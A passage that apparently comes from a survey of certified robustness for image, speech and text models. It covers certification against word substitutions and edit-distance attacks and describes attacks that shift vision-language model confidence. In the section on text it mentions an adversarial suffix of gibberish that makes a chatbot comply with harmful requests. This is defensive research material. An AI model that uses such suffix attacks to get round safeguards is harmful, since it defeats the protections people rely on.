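SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training to smoothing, gave a 30% larger average radius than training with noise alone, but its accuracy on corrupted pictures was slightly lower at both severities. MACER had the highest accuracy of the five but not the largest radius, so choosing by certified radius would have missed the most accurate classifier. The paper's own training method had the best overall averages for both radius and accuracy, so the two can improve together.

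Norm robustness seems to carry over to new kinds of pictures. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained models on pictures from several domains and tested them on a domain the models had never seen. Both empirical and certified robustness generalised to the new domain, though the degree was not closely related to how similar the domains looked. The test changed only the source of the clean inputs, and the attacker still had to stay within a norm ball.

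*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that defences with a common target can also share weaknesses. It tested vision-language systems that used either CLIP, which is an ordinary image encoder, or one of three encoders trained for robustness. Attacks made on CLIP hardly ever worked against the robust encoders, but attacks made on one robust encoder worked more often against the others. An organisation that backs up one robust model with another may get less protection than it expects. The experiment compared encoders trained to resist attacks, so it doesn't show whether certified models share weaknesses in the same way.

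### Speech, text and models that answer in words

Additive changes are natural for audio, because a recording is a list of numbers and a second sound adds to those numbers. Mangal and colleagues give the example of a recording that people hear as "What is the time?" but a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting". Norm limits also suit measurements such as the packet counts in network intrusion detection, since an attacker can raise or lower them gradually.

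Text is different because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a certifier can put a norm ball around the embedding. But most points in that ball don't correspond to any word, and the replacement word an attacker chooses may lie outside it.

Li and colleagues list methods that certify against word substitutions instead. The developer lists the allowed replacements for each word. In a ten-word sentence with five alternatives per word, the attacker can choose from 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sentences. A certifier can cover them all by drawing a box around the embeddings of each word and its alternatives, then computing bounds on the network's output over all ten boxes. The same technique is used for L∞ balls in images, but here the list of replacements determines the size of the boxes. The bounds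 may be loose, because the boxes also contain many points that are not words.

A list of substitutions does not cover added text. Mangal and colleagues describe an attack that appends a string of gibberish to a harmful request to make a chatbot comply. Cullen and colleagues point to certificates based on edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. Such a certificate covers a suffix only if the certified number of edits is at least the length of the suffix.

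Large language models also produce free text rather than a label from a short list. A guarantee that the output never changes would be too strict for a chatbot, since two differently worded answers may be equally good. A developer could more easily certify a separate filter that labels each request as harmful or harmless.

In 2023, Mangal and colleagues suggested that transformers with known Lipschitz constants could make some security guarantees possible for language models. Transformers still have smaller certified radii than convolutional networks, and even a good Lipschitz bound would give little protection if replacing one word changed the embedding by a large distance.

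A norm ball is a natural limit on changes to the pictures a vision-language model accepts, but an attacker may want to change something other than the model's answer. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports attacks on how confident a model appears to be. The paper measures the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Altered pictures lowered this probability by 0.44 to 0.51 for Gemma-3-12B and by 0.71 to 0.76 for LLaVA-OV-7B. Since the probability cannot exceed 1, LLaVA-OV-7B must have given wrong answers higher confidence than right ones most of the time on the altered pictures.

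The same pictures had little effect on other models, with average drops of at most 0.024, so the attacker needed access to the model being attacked. A certificate that the answer stays the same would not rule out this attack, because the confidence can change without the answer changing. A defender who uses confidence to decide which answers a person should check would need a separate guarantee for the confidence.
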